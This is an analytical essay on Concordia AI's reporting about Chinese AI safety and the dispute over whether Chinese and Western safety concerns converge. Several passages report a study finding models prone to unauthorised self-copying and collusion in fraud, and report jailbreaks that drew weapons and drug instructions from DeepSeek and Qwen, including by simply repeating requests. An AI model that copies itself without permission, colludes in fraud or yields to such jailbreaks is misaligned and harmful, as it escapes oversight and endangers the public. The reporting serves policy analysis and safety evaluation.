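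Concordia's close relations with Chinese companies probably helped it learn little more in this case, since FAR.AI could stress-test the same model from outside. The commission is more interesting for what it shows about DeepSeek, which agreed in advance to let a third party publish whatever it found. If other Chinese companies did the same, Western researchers would learn more about Chinese models than they could from government statements.

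A fixed fee removes any reward for a favourable result in this report, but it does not remove the wish to be hired again or to attract other companies. This concern is stronger because Concordia AI also covers DeepSeek in its newsletter. On 15 October it advertised an item on how DeepSeek was dealing with reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Six weeks later it published the assessment DeepSeek had paid for. Concordia AI and DeepSeek may well have had a contract by October, and a newsletter should tell readers each time it covers a client.

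### Reporting on its own partners

Payment is only one source of conflict. Concordia also helps to build the institutions whose progress it reports.

In 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia co-wrote and published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It proposes "red lines" for dangers that developers should treat as intolerable and "yellow lines" as early warnings. The lab co-authored roughly one in ten of the safety papers in Concordia's 2026 report. Its director, Zhou Bowen, spoke that summer at the forum Concordia hosts at WAIC.

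Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, from spring 2026, reports that Zhou is the first chair of a new AI safety working group at TC260, and that he wanted the group to anticipate frontier risks and explore international recognition of test results. Concordia reasonably concluded that AI safety was becoming a higher priority for the committee. The item identifies Zhou only as director of the laboratory and does not mention that the laboratory has co-authored work with Concordia.

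Concordia treats the AI Industry Alliance, a government-backed association, similarly. In the 2024 report, it called the alliance's safety committee the most active on frontier safety. Nearly 30 slides later, in a list of its own achievements, Concordia mentioned that the committee had chosen it as "deputy chief expert". It calls the committee the "Safety and Security Governance Committee" on the first slide and the "AI Safety Governance Committee" on the second, so a reader could miss that they are the same. Issue 26 praises the alliance's record on the safety of AI agents without mentioning the connection.

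According to GovAI, Tse also advises WAIC on AI governance and serves as an expert for a national think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology. These posts are consistent with Concordia's statement that no government funds it. But influence can come through invitations and appointments as well as money, and Concordia would find it hard to rebuild a good reputation with officials if it lost one.

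Concordia's work on diplomacy gives it a different incentive, to find that more dialogue is needed. Ng, who co-wrote the 2024 report, manages Concordia's engagement with the United Nations, the global AI safety summits and Track 2 dialogues, according to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*. In the report, she and her co-authors counted eight dialogues on AI between China and the West since 2022. Only two concentrated on frontier AI, which they described as a gap. That judgment may well be right, but Concordia's own work includes filling such gaps.

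Concordia AI's roles as observer and participant are hardest to separate at WAIC. In the headline of a post on 17 July 2026, Concordia announced that President Xi was attending the conference for the first time. In the line below, it invited readers to its own forum there. Coverage that makes WAIC look impressive also makes the forum look more important, and the forum needs the organizers' goodwill.

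There is little sign that this made Concordia gullible about the conference. The two announcements in 2025 that the hosts most wanted foreigners to admire were China's new Global AI Governance Action Plan and a proposed international AI organization. After the meeting, Concordia AI's *Special Edition* said it was unclear how China would implement the plan and called the details of the organization vague.

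Participation probably helps Concordia most in choosing what to read. Issue 26 is almost entirely about public documents, but someone who works with TC260's members and the drafters of model AI laws has a better idea of which documents will matter. In the 2024 report, Concordia similarly claimed that its work in the field gave it a "unique position" to understand developments. Readers can't easily test this claim, because private knowledge can shape a selection without being cited. Concordia could easily disclose a partnership beside the item it concerns, which would let readers decide how much to discount the item.

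### What the newsletter criticizes and what it leaves out

A typical item in the newsletter summarizes the background and content, followed by a paragraph headed "Implications". Concordia AI usually puts its criticism there, usually by noting that something is missing. In late 2025, it pointed out that China's white paper on arms control discussed AI and chemicals but not other AI-driven weapons risks or cyber misuse. After Xi told President Trump that the two countries had good prospects for cooperating on AI, *AI Safety in China #23* added that Xi had not elaborated and that the American side had not acknowledged discussing AI.

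In the sharpest example from issue 26, Concordia AI raised concerns about the new version of CAICT's benchmark that an engagement skeptic could have raised in a harsher tone. It welcomed the benchmark's coverage of frontier risks, but noted that the results CAICT published during 2025 had been narrower than its original plan. The tests announced for early 2026 covered only some of the new categories, and it was unclear when the rest would follow.

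Concordia AI's treatment of each subject is more balanced than its choice of subjects. It looks for signs of concern about frontier risks and puts them near the top. The first highlight it listed for *AI Safety in China #25*, on 2 February 2026, was a reference to "loss of control" in state media. In a later issue, it described a report on standards for AI agents that dealt mainly with data leaks and unauthorized use of tools, then picked out two measures for restricting and interrupting agents as "suggesting some concern about loss of human control". The measures may reflect that concern, but they would also be useful to a company that only wanted to stop its software from deleting files.

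This is a legitimate way for a newsletter on frontier safety to choose passages, since its readers would otherwise have to search long documents for the few that concern them. But someone who reads only the newsletter will see those passages far more often than a Chinese official does, and may come to think they dominate Chinese policy.

Censorship is the largest omission. The text of the 2024 report never uses the word. It says China's generative AI standard focuses on "content security" and explains how the standard works, including a requirement that 96% of sampled training data comply, but does not explain that the content in question includes political speech. The term "political security" appears only in one bullet point about an article by a military engineer. Issue 26 lists "content safety" among the subjects of CAICT's tests, also without explaining the term. It names an official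 from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security as a vice-chair of the TC260 working group, but does not discuss what the police might want from AI safety standards.

Other organizations treat the Party's political goals as central. Human Rights in China, in a digital rights report (HRIC 2026), cites a July 2026 study that found political requirements were increasingly part of China's technical standards for generative AI. China Media Project argues that the Party's political goals seriously constrain individual Chinese companies and scientists. If so, they presumably also constrain Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that writes about those companies and scientists.

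Concordia can point out that it told readers it would cover frontier risks, which interest most Western safety researchers, and that many other people write about Chinese censorship. This is a good defence of leaving censorship out of a count of alignment papers. It works less well for the generative AI standard, because Concordia chose to describe that document but omitted the first item on its list of risks, which it could have covered in a single sentence.

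Outsiders cannot tell whether Concordia omits such sentences out of caution, out of habit or because it thinks them irrelevant. It has written frankly about weak safeguards, vague plans and missing tests, all subjects that Chinese officials and companies discuss themselves. It has been much blunter about Washington. In a Time op-ed that the newsletter excerpted, Tse described a "reckless race to the bottom" as the United States hurried to outpace China. Neither the 2024 report nor issue 26 contains anything comparable about Beijing. Concordia's criticisms of Chinese safety work deserve a good deal of weight because it had reasons not to make them, but its silence about the Party's political aims is not evidence that those aims are unimportant.

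## The dispute over whether Chinese and Western views of AI safety are converging

A 2025 dispute among other interpreters centred on censorship, which Concordia's reports mostly leave out. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of Carnegie had argued that Chinese scientists, officials and companies increasingly worried about the same catastrophic risks as their Western counterparts. Alex Colville of the China Media Project objected that the Chinese state puts political control first when it talks about AI safety. The disagreement matters for cooperation because two governments that mean different dangers by "AI safety" could sign an agreement and later discover that they had promised different things.

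### Sheehan's case in 2024

Sheehan (2024) wrote in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* of "mounting evidence" that China shared Western concerns about extreme risks from AI. He said this had been unclear for most of the previous five years.

Sheehan first cited Chinese scientists as evidence. In 2021 Gao Wen, the director of a major Chinese AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper warning that if machines improved themselves until they far surpassed human thinking, the result would "inevitably be catastrophic" without countermeasures. Gao was also the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI. In 2023 Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University and a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, co-wrote a paper with Western researchers that mentioned human extinction. Sheehan gave weight to these scientists because academics tend to fill the Chinese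 government's advisory bodies, and company executives have less say in public debate in China than in America.

Official language changed later and less clearly. For years leaders had called for AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", but the context suggested that they mainly wanted national control over the technology. In October 2023 Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative called for keeping AI under human control, and a few weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier risks at the UK's AI Safety Summit. Sheehan did not treat the signature as proof of concern about those risks, since Beijing also feared being excluded from international rule-making. The Third Plenum decision of July 2024 was better evidence because it was a high-ranking document written for Chinese officials.

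### Twelve characters in the Third Plenum decision

The clause reads 建立人工智能安全监管制度. Its words are, in order, "establish", "artificial intelligence", *anquan*, "supervision" or "regulation", and "system". Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, a collection of excerpts for ChinaTalk, prints the Chinese beside the official English. Sheehan offered a more direct translation, and Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) gave a third on the day the text came out.

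| Translator | English version | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The Party's official translators | "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" | AI may be dangerous in itself, and someone should keep watch over it |
| Sheehan | "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system" | The same danger, but with a regulator and probably binding rules |
| Bloomberg | "AI security supervision system" | Protection of networks, information or the state |

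All three translations are possible readings of the Chinese. The official version is the mildest about regulation, since *jianguan* (监管) is the ordinary word for what a regulator does. The official translators also rendered *anquan* in two ways within one sentence. In the preceding clause, which promises to strengthen the "cybersecurity system", they used a fixed term, but for AI they were free to choose and picked "safety". They were writing for foreigners, so their choice is better evidence of how Beijing wanted the clause to sound abroad than of what its drafters meant.

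Sheehan relied more on the clause's position than on its wording. The clause appears in the part of the decision on national security, under public security, after disaster relief, food and drug safety, and early warning of biological threats. A separate clause, in a passage about cyberspace and public opinion, covers generative AI. Sheehan therefore said "with confidence" that AI safety here did not refer to the content AI produces. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, also noted the clause's placement alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters.

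This is a good argument against one meaning of *anquan*, but it does not show which of the others the drafters meant. A list of threats to public safety could include AI that escapes human control, but it could equally include AI-assisted fraud or an attack on the power grid. The Party's follow-up texts did not settle the matter. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and "norms of international relations", while an op-ed in the People's Daily called for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models. Sheehan concluded that the documents gave "a mixed picture". He had been less restrained on social media. Bit Wise reported that he wrote "Big deal, imho" and called the clause the clearest indication yet that concern about AI safety had reached top leaders.

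Other analysts drew the opposite conclusion from the same decision. Hutong Research's *Resolution Articulates Continuity with Incremental Reforms* (2024), published a day after the decision was released, told the firm's clients that Beijing still viewed AI governance "from a content-centric lens". It cited the clause on generative AI and argued that Chinese regulators had succeeded in controlling the internet and were applying the same approach to AI. Unlike Sheehan, it did not mention both clauses, so a client who read only Hutong's analysis would have expected nothing but more censorship rules.

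The claim also carried fewer hedges as it was repeated. An October article from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) described China's highest leaders as "increasingly wary of catastrophic AI risks" and named the plenum decision as the most critical evidence. It also reported that Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had explicitly called for measures to prevent loss of human control. Those remarks are better evidence because they at least name the danger, though some of them may have been meant for foreign audiences, while the plenum decision was plainly domestic.

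Sheehan considered a binding agreement on frontier AI a long shot, and he quoted a saying popular among Chinese policy advisers, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." But he thought narrow technical exchanges might be possible. During the Cold War, the United States had shared technology with the Soviet Union for preventing accidental nuclear detonations, because each side was safer if the other had it. Such exchanges require both sides to recognize a common threat, and he thought they were closer to doing so than they had been a year earlier.

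### Seventeen companies and a "surprising consensus"

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a set of AI safety commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared them with those that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments. Singer saw "a surprising consensus among leading AI developers in both countries" about the need for safeguards.

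Both documents promise red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, openness about what models can do, and an internal organization to keep them secure. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer reasonably inferred that the Chinese drafters had worked from the Seoul text. He thought this fitted a pattern in which China launches a domestic version of an idea, in the Party's own vocabulary, before joining the international one. Xi had announced his governance initiative about two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration.

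Singer also reported an important difference over red lines, meaning levels of dangerous capability that a model should not cross. Under the Seoul commitments, companies are to set red lines and say what they will do if a model crosses one. The Chinese commitments have more on data security and open-source models, but no equivalent focus on red lines. Singer suggested that Beijing did not want to look restrictive after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. A company promises much less if it agrees to look for severe threats without saying what finding would make it stop. The consensus in Singer's opening therefore covered the need for safeguards but not red lines, which are the hardest part of them.

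It is also unclear whose consensus the commitments reflected. CAICT announced them, and an industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led the effort. Singer counted the alliance's role in the commitments' favour, because its earlier pledges had preceded binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. But the companies may have signed to oblige the ministry. Their signatures are decent evidence that some officials wanted a Chinese counterpart to the Seoul commitments, but weaker evidence of what DeepSeek's engineers think.

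### Jack Clark's headline

The shortest version of the claim reached a much larger audience of AI researchers. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) put "China cares about the same safety risks as us" in the title of *Import AI 422*, the 28 July issue of his newsletter.

Clark was summarizing *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested about 20 Chinese and Western models for risks including help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, and copying themselves to other machines without permission. Clark found "almost a 1:1 overlap" with the risks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report on when they release models. Alibaba's Qwen models showed the greatest risk of uncontrolled self-copying, and a DeepSeek model was the most inclined to collude with other AI agents in fraud. A state-backed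 laboratory would have had little reason to publish results so unfavourable to Chinese companies if it only wanted to reassure foreigners.

In the body of the newsletter, Clark made the narrower claim that there was "some agreement across Chinese and Western researchers about what to study". The title had referred to one laboratory as "China" and treated a shared list of tests as shared concern. Clark also considered two of the experiments poorly constructed. He found it notable that the study left out what he called the "don't say tiananmen eval", a check many Chinese companies run on whether their models follow Party doctrine.

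### Colville's objection

Colville had been closer to Sheehan's view a year earlier. In September 2024 he wrote for the China Media Project that AI safety had "moved rapidly up the Party's agenda", and he translated the plenum clause just as Sheehan had. The following week he published an interview with Sheehan, *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024), in which he asked how Chinese views had changed compared with those of the United States and Europe. Sheehan answered that when the Party talked about AI, it had mostly used *anquan* to mean ideological security and political stability, but had begun to use it more as Westerners use "safety". He described only an "emerging area" where scientists on both sides might be talking about the same thing.

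By July 2025 Colville thought Western researchers had greatly overstated how far Chinese and Western views of AI safety were converging. In an article for the China Media Project, he named Sheehan, Singer and Clark, and called the December commitments a perfect example of "imagined convergence".

He compared the commitments with the CAC-backed national standard for generative AI, which lists 31 risks, starting with breaches of "core socialist values". The standard also sets specific Chinese requirements for red-teaming, which Singer had found in both sets of commitments. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language and type of content the service offers, and update it at least once a month.

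Colville learned what such questions might look like from a set of samples sold as a supplement to the standard. A body that played a key role in drafting the standard helped write them. According to these samples, advocating human rights can threaten state power, the democratization of Taiwan "undermines national unity", academic research or public art can count as terrorism and extremism, and negative foreign opinion of China can endanger national security.

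Colville then connected the standard to the commitments by noting that ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to it, as had two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. The standard had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so the companies knew about it when they signed in December. He concluded that the standard was probably a fair guide to what "AI safety and security" mainly meant in the commitments, namely a Party-led effort that puts political security first.

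Finally, Colville asked three chatbots, from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's chatbots named no programmes and replied that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's recommended some, but added praise for the government's work and a reminder about "maintaining national unity and social harmony". When asked about Taiwan's democratization process, Zhipu's chatbot replied that there was no such thing. Colville pointed out that Zhipu regularly sends people to international meetings on AI safety.

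### How much the objection proves

Colville slightly overstated the claims he was criticizing. Singer had found "strong similarity" between two sets of commitments, but Colville presented the phrase as a judgement about how the Chinese and international AI communities think. Singer's own talk of consensus encouraged that reading. Colville also took Clark's claim from the title and did not mention that Clark himself had noticed the missing political tests.

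The chatbot answers confirm that content rules affect what Chinese models say about Uyghurs and Taiwan, which none of the three Western authors had denied. Sheehan had told Colville in the 2024 interview that the CAC was still "very, very hands-on", constantly testing models and changing its view of what content was unacceptable. The answers don't help resolve the dispute, because a company that trains its model to avoid Taiwan may or may not also test whether it helps people make nerve gas, and nobody can tell which from the model's answer to a question about cultural exchanges.

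The overlap of signatories is more informative, but it supports less than Colville concluded from it. A company that wants to sell a chatbot in China has to meet the standard, so it has every reason to help write it, whatever its other concerns. The two documents also came from different parts of the state. The standard came from a committee that works with the CAC, and the commitments came from an alliance under the industry ministry. The wording of the commitments came largely from Seoul, where it referred to catastrophic risks. But when Chinese companies promised to do red-teaming, they already had an official template for it, with 2,000 questions and a political list at the top. They could probably have kept much of that promise by doing what the CAC already required.

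There is good evidence that Chinese institutions use one word for both concerns and work on both. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie paper published a month before Colville's article, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) described Chinese evaluations that cover both outputs harmful to the country's image and advice on making dangerous chemicals, though they cautioned that the quality of the tests was sometimes unclear. The standard's history shows the same mixture, since TC260 based it on a document that covered long-term risks but omitted those risks from the standard.

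So political control does not show that China ignores frontier risks. Colville's claim about priorities is much better supported. Chinese companies must satisfy the state about political content before launching a product, while the texts that discuss loss of control are mostly non-binding frameworks, reports and promises. Telling Western readers only that both sides "care about the same risks" leaves out this difference in enforcement.

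Colville also made an argument that the evidence in the Carnegie paper does not address. He cited the AI safety writer Benjamin Hilton, who counts AI helping authoritarian governments manipulate information and shape public opinion among its catastrophic risks. For anyone who shares this view, China's content rules are part of the danger, and agreement about rogue AI does not offset them. Safety and censorship are also hard to separate in practice. The training that makes a model refuse to discuss nerve gas can make it refuse to discuss Taiwan, so some technical help with safety would be help with censorship too. A researcher who worries only about loss of control can reasonably set this argument aside.

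### From Uyghurs to anthrax

In late 2025, Colville responded in *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* to a Nature op-ed that urged other governments to join China's proposed international AI organization. This time his evidence came from testing, with his colleagues, whether Chinese models would help with weapons and drugs. Using an old trick for getting around safeguards, they took about five minutes to get instructions for making anthrax, fentanyl and explosives from DeepSeek's R1, and detailed recipes from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. When they tried one of the prompts on ChatGPT, OpenAI closed their accounts.

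These tests bear directly on frontier risks, so the article challenges the convergence claim more strongly than the one from July. Colville also found in DeepSeek's own technical papers that people could break its safeguards up to three times as often as those of comparable models. He asked why a country so devoted to regulating AI trails on something so basic. Part of his answer was that AI is primarily a means of raising China's standing. A commentary published with the CAC's newer safety framework said the framework would help "gain international trust" so that Chinese AI could expand abroad.

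Weak safeguards have other possible causes. Colville later suggested that American export controls were partly responsible, since laboratories short of computing power prioritize building models over testing them. The gap also follows national lines less closely than he implied. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a 2026 podcast essay, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are the hardest to misuse, Google's and xAI's are easier, and Chinese ones are easier still. Most of the difference between the countries disappears if OpenAI and Anthropic are left out.

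One of the two sources for that ranking was Concordia's public monitor, which covers 47 models. Colville had complained that "well-connected groups" like Concordia amplify China's regulations and promises. His complaint is fair for some of Concordia's newsletter, but Concordia also publishes figures that support him on the safeguards that worried him most.

### The more guarded view of October 2025

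Singer returned to the subject in October 2025 with *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article written with Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest. The article was mainly about the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of existing institutions that represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes. It also reviewed what had happened since to the earlier evidence for convergence.

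Chinese companies reaffirmed the December commitments in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek, which Singer had named in the title of his January article, was absent. Elmgren and his co-authors wrote that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese companies that signed had fulfilled them. In January, Singer had hoped that more Chinese companies would sign and would publish safety frameworks, as Western companies were doing. Nine months later, the evidence suggested that Chinese companies' promises had moved closer to those of Western companies than their practices had.

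The plenum clause had not produced much either. Many observers had expected it to lead to a Chinese institute that would test advanced models at home. The three authors called the new association "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". They judged frontier safety to be a lower priority in China than AI development and economic growth.

They were more impressed by Shanghai AI Lab, and agreed with Clark that its study showed closer convergence in the risks it examined and the methods it used. The laboratory had used testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute. They also mentioned that Concordia had worked on the study, which Clark's summary leaves out. The best-known version of the convergence claim therefore rested partly on the work of an organization whose business includes explaining Chinese AI safety to foreigners. Concordia knows Western safety research well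 and would be expected to choose tests that Western readers recognize, though this does not make the results wrong, and the tests were public.

Neither Sheehan nor Singer seems to have answered Colville directly. The October article does not mention him or the control of political content. It treats economic growth as the main competitor to safety, whereas Colville thought the competitor was the Party's hold on information. The article's caution can't be credited to Colville, because it drew heavily on the June paper, in which the same authors had already written that the government probably backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions. In his interview with Colville, ten months before the criticism, Sheehan drew a distinction that could serve as a reply, between the CAC's daily policing of content and leaders' newer worries about catastrophe. Sheehan or Singer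 could usefully have explained what the companies thought red-teaming meant when they signed.

### What 2026 added

Xi's language had become more specific before 2026. At the Politburo study session in April 2025, he called the risks of AI "unprecedented", and ChinaTalk noticed that his proposals for managing them resembled documents the new association had handed out in Paris two months earlier. If the resemblance is not a coincidence, scientists worried about catastrophic risk had found a way to influence the top leadership, as Sheehan suspected in 2024.

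Some people involved in Chinese policy still seemed undecided about frontier safety in September 2025. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, from May 2026, one speaker recalled asking them about it that month. They replied that it was on the agenda but that "we don't know what we think about it" yet. The speaker thought that Anthropic's Mythos had changed the situation more than anything else since then.

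The most concrete step was TC260's new working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab. According to Concordia AI, a group that also covered subjects such as quantum computing had previously handled most of this work. Zhou's vice-chairs include a researcher from CAICT, as well as officials from a police research institute and a government centre that evaluates information security. People with both ideas of *anquan* will therefore be writing standards together. A standard requiring tests for weapons misuse or loss of control would be the strongest support yet for Sheehan's argument, while one covering only content and data would support Colville's.

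Xi's speech on loss of control followed in July 2026. Trivium China (2026) reported that Xi had raised serious questions about AI's practical and existential dangers, and that he wanted new laws and risk-monitoring systems. It expected China to put more effort into AI safety and perhaps to restrict the release of open models. DigiChina's contributors were less sure what to make of the speech, but it made explicit that Xi had loss of control in mind, which readers previously had to infer from the order of items in a Party document.

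After moving to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), Colville continued to find political meanings in safety rules. In ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*, he noted that China's new regulation on AI companions forbids them to encourage "unsafe behaviours" in minors. He explained that in Chinese regulations this term can include support for independent journalism. He also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had got past DeepSeek's refusals on cybersecurity tasks by repeating the request a few times.

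He had revised his view on open models, though. In late 2025 he had argued that Xi's promise of open-source cooperation made a U-turn on open models impossible, even if safety required one. By July 2026 he thought the official slogan, "open source and openness", was vague enough for Beijing to withhold its most advanced models. This matters to the dispute because Chinese companies have won users around the world by giving models away. If Beijing restricted those models on safety grounds, it would give up something valuable, which neither the plenum clause nor the December commitments required. But it could also impose the same restriction to keep a powerful model from its rivals, and outsiders would have trouble telling the two motives apart.

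Carnegie has since shifted its emphasis away from convergence. A July article from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that nobody in China or the United States yet knows how to keep increasingly powerful AI safe, so it matters far more that both countries get better at safety than that they agree to do the same things. Progress on safety is a more useful standard than whether China "cares", because outsiders can partly check it by testing the models. By that standard, a Western researcher can learn more from DeepSeek's weak safeguards than from any translation of the plenum clause.

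## How safety forums, podcasts and laboratories took up the claim that China is serious about AI safety

Sheehan, Singer and Colville argued over the details of Chinese documents. Podcast listeners and forum readers more often encountered a simpler claim, that China is serious about AI safety. Much of the evidence for it came from Concordia AI. Concordia's reports contain caveats, but other people's summaries often left them out, and sometimes Concordia's own summaries did too.

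### From Concordia's slides to Time magazine

Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia appeared on a Carnegie Council podcast on 9 May 2024, five days before they published the second edition of *State of AI Safety in China*. The Council claimed that AI safety in China was more advanced than people appreciated. That could be true even if Chinese safety work were weak, since it depends on how little Western listeners knew. Ng began by noting that some influential voices had argued that China did not care about AI risks, and asked how much it did care and whether it would do anything meaningful about them.

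Concordia gave a mixed answer in its 2024 report. It wrote in the executive summary that several influential industry associations had set up projects on AI safety and security, but that these focused mainly on content and data security. In the body of the report, it added that top leaders showed no apparent focus on frontier safety. The summary left this out and described the leaders only as interested in developing large models "while balancing risk prevention", without specifying which risks.

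Tse (2025) took the claim to a general American audience on 13 August 2025 in the Time article *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* He rejected the excuse that America need not bother with safety because China doesn't. He quoted Ding Xuexiang, one of China's top leaders, who had said at Davos that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes are under control. He also regretted that the two governments had not met to discuss AI's risks since May 2024.

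Tse wrote that Xi Jinping had warned of "unprecedented" risks at a Politburo study session, and that China's national emergency plan listed AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. He said regulators required safety assessments before generative AI products could launch, and had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market. He added that China had issued more national AI standards in half a year than in the previous three years combined, and that its output of frontier AI safety papers had more than doubled in a year.

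All of this may be accurate, but most of it reveals little about frontier risks. The pre-launch assessments largely cover content, including political content, and the 3,500 products presumably broke similar rules. Tse counted AI standards, which need not be about safety, and the papers came mostly from universities. He didn't draw these distinctions, so Time readers would naturally take "safety" to mean protection against dangerous AI throughout. The Politburo session is the strongest item because it at least involves the top leadership. Two of the paragraph's links lead to a 2025 report by Concordia, Tse's own organization.

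Concordia AI's newsletter, which presumably had far fewer readers than Time, was more careful that year. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) said that Chinese institutions had "framed" the China AI Safety and Development Association as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, but did not say that it was one. Later that year Concordia AI also reported that CAICT had ranked loss of control fairly low.

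Even if Tse was right about China, his conclusion about America needs more support. If China is serious about AI safety, the United States has one less excuse for racing, but it would still need its own reasons to regulate. China's leaders could also fear losing control of AI and still want to win the race.

### An interviewer who went to look

Tse made the case at greater length in *Chinese AI*, an October 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The host, Nathan Labenz, had recently attended a conference in Berkeley where many people, including technical staff at leading AI developers, assumed that China would never slow down or didn't care about safety. He said that Americans used such assumptions to justify fast scaling, military partnerships and export controls.

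Labenz accepted much of Tse's account but made clear to listeners that it was Tse's. He said that, "per Brian's telling," the Chinese AI community thought less about AGI timelines and more about practical applications. He admitted that he had never been to China and claimed no expertise in its politics. He concluded that anyone who used China to justify apparently reckless plans should bear the burden of proof.

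The standard that companies must meet before launching a generative AI product omits loss of control, and the TC260 framework that discusses it isn't binding. He didn't make this distinction in his introduction, where he said that China's national AI safety standards explicitly address catastrophic risks, including loss of control.

Labenz also pointed out that China had recently refused to buy Nvidia's H20 chips, and asked why a country racing to AGI at any cost would do that. The refusal is some evidence against an all-out race. But a government might also refuse the chips to push its companies onto Chinese ones, so that they could compete without depending on Washington.

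Tse's career helps explain why Western laboratories listened to him. He told Labenz that he had presented his work at Google DeepMind in London and, around 2019, had advised OpenAI on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. Clark, at Anthropic, ran a newsletter headline about a study that Concordia had worked on.

In July 2026 Labenz spent two weeks in China, paying his own way apart from about half a dozen meals. In the Cognitive Revolution episode that followed, he used Concordia's paper database and model tests to answer what he called the "but China" objection to American safety rules. He was more specific about China's weaknesses than he had been before the trip, conceding at the start that Chinese safeguards were weaker and criticizing the Chinese companies that had not kept their Seoul commitments.

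Labenz's sharpest criticism concerned open models. Chinese officials seemed comfortable releasing them partly because they believed they could suppress a dangerous one at home by pressuring cloud providers and tracking down unregistered operators. He thought they might be right about China, but no other government has that power, so the release of a dangerous model would be permanent everywhere else.

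The trip also gave him evidence that hadn't come through the usual interpreters. He attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University, where speakers named safety centres in Berkeley and London as their models. He could find no English-language coverage of the launch. He also learned that one large Chinese technology company used an AI agent to produce daily reports on American safety debates. But he asked a professor who had published widely on AI safety whether colleagues ever spent lunch comparing their estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe. The professor said no and asked whether Americans did that.

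### What forum readers did with the summaries

Readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where many people discuss AI safety, often knew more about the caveats than podcast listeners did, because people pasted in Concordia's summaries whole. *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), an Effective Altruism Forum post about the first edition of Concordia's report, added little to the summary except that the report looked "quite informative", and it received no comments. According to the summary, China was not yet using its regulatory tools against frontier risks, Chinese laboratories' published tests mostly covered truthfulness and toxic content, and data on Chinese public opinion were badly lacking.

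The 2024 summary prompted more discussion. One LessWrong commenter pasted it into a thread before reading the full report, and concluded that people in China did discuss AI safety, sometimes even extinction, though far less prominently than Americans did. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum was less impressed by the summary, and thought the Chinese activity seemed small, mostly derived from Western ideas, and concentrated among academics and local governments, with little from the heads of top laboratories.

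Another LessWrong reader found an essay by China's science minister through Concordia and read it in Google Translate. The reader concluded that Beijing wanted AI much as it wanted any useful technology, and showed little interest in AGI. Concordia had already noted that the essay contained little discussion of frontier safety.

These readers were more cautious than the Carnegie Council was in its introduction. But the 2024 summary omitted a caveat that Concordia included in the body of the report, so people who relied on the summary would have missed it.

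Some people had rejected the optimistic view before Concordia published its first report. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (Lao Mein, 2023), posted in April 2023 by a LessWrong user writing from China, called China's new AI guidelines a public-relations statement that nobody there was talking about. Lao Mein thought Western optimism came from not knowing how Beijing works. A government can regulate AI to protect stability at home without wanting a treaty to limit it. Chinese scientists also know which phrases help to get a paper published in the West, so a Beijing professor's written expression of worry proves little. Lao Mein could find only one significant safety group, Concordia, which is called Anyuan in Chinese.

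One commenter complained that the post contained almost no evidence and no links. Another said that a Chinese magazine's interview with them about AI safety had received more than 100,000 views and only positive comments. Lao Mein's point about treaties is a good one and doesn't depend on links. But the number of Chinese safety papers has since made it hard to defend the empirical claim that years of effort had produced no field of AI safety in China.

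80,000 Hours was more neutral. In a podcast episode on Chinese AI, it asked whether the country's regulation showed a real commitment to safety or only more control of information.

### A reading list and the people who checked it

Newcomers who want more detail than a podcast offers may well turn to the reference list on China and AI that Wagner and colleagues compiled as volunteers. They published it in February 2024 and updated it in August 2025. It covers topics ranging from Party institutions to data centres.

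The list depends heavily on a few sources for what people in China think about advanced AI. Five sources produced 16 of the 24 recommended items in its parts on AGI, scientists and industry, not counting primary documents: Concordia produced seven, CSET and Carnegie three each, Ding two (one with a co-author) and ChinaTalk one. The list uses a much wider range of sources for chips and the military.

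Ding, Jason Zhou of Concordia and Oliver Guest commented on drafts, and all three have work on the list. Siddiqui, one of the compilers, also has work on it. In the 2024 report that Zhou co-wrote, Concordia mentioned that Ding had recommended the previous edition. Wagner became the first-named author of Concordia's 2026 report.

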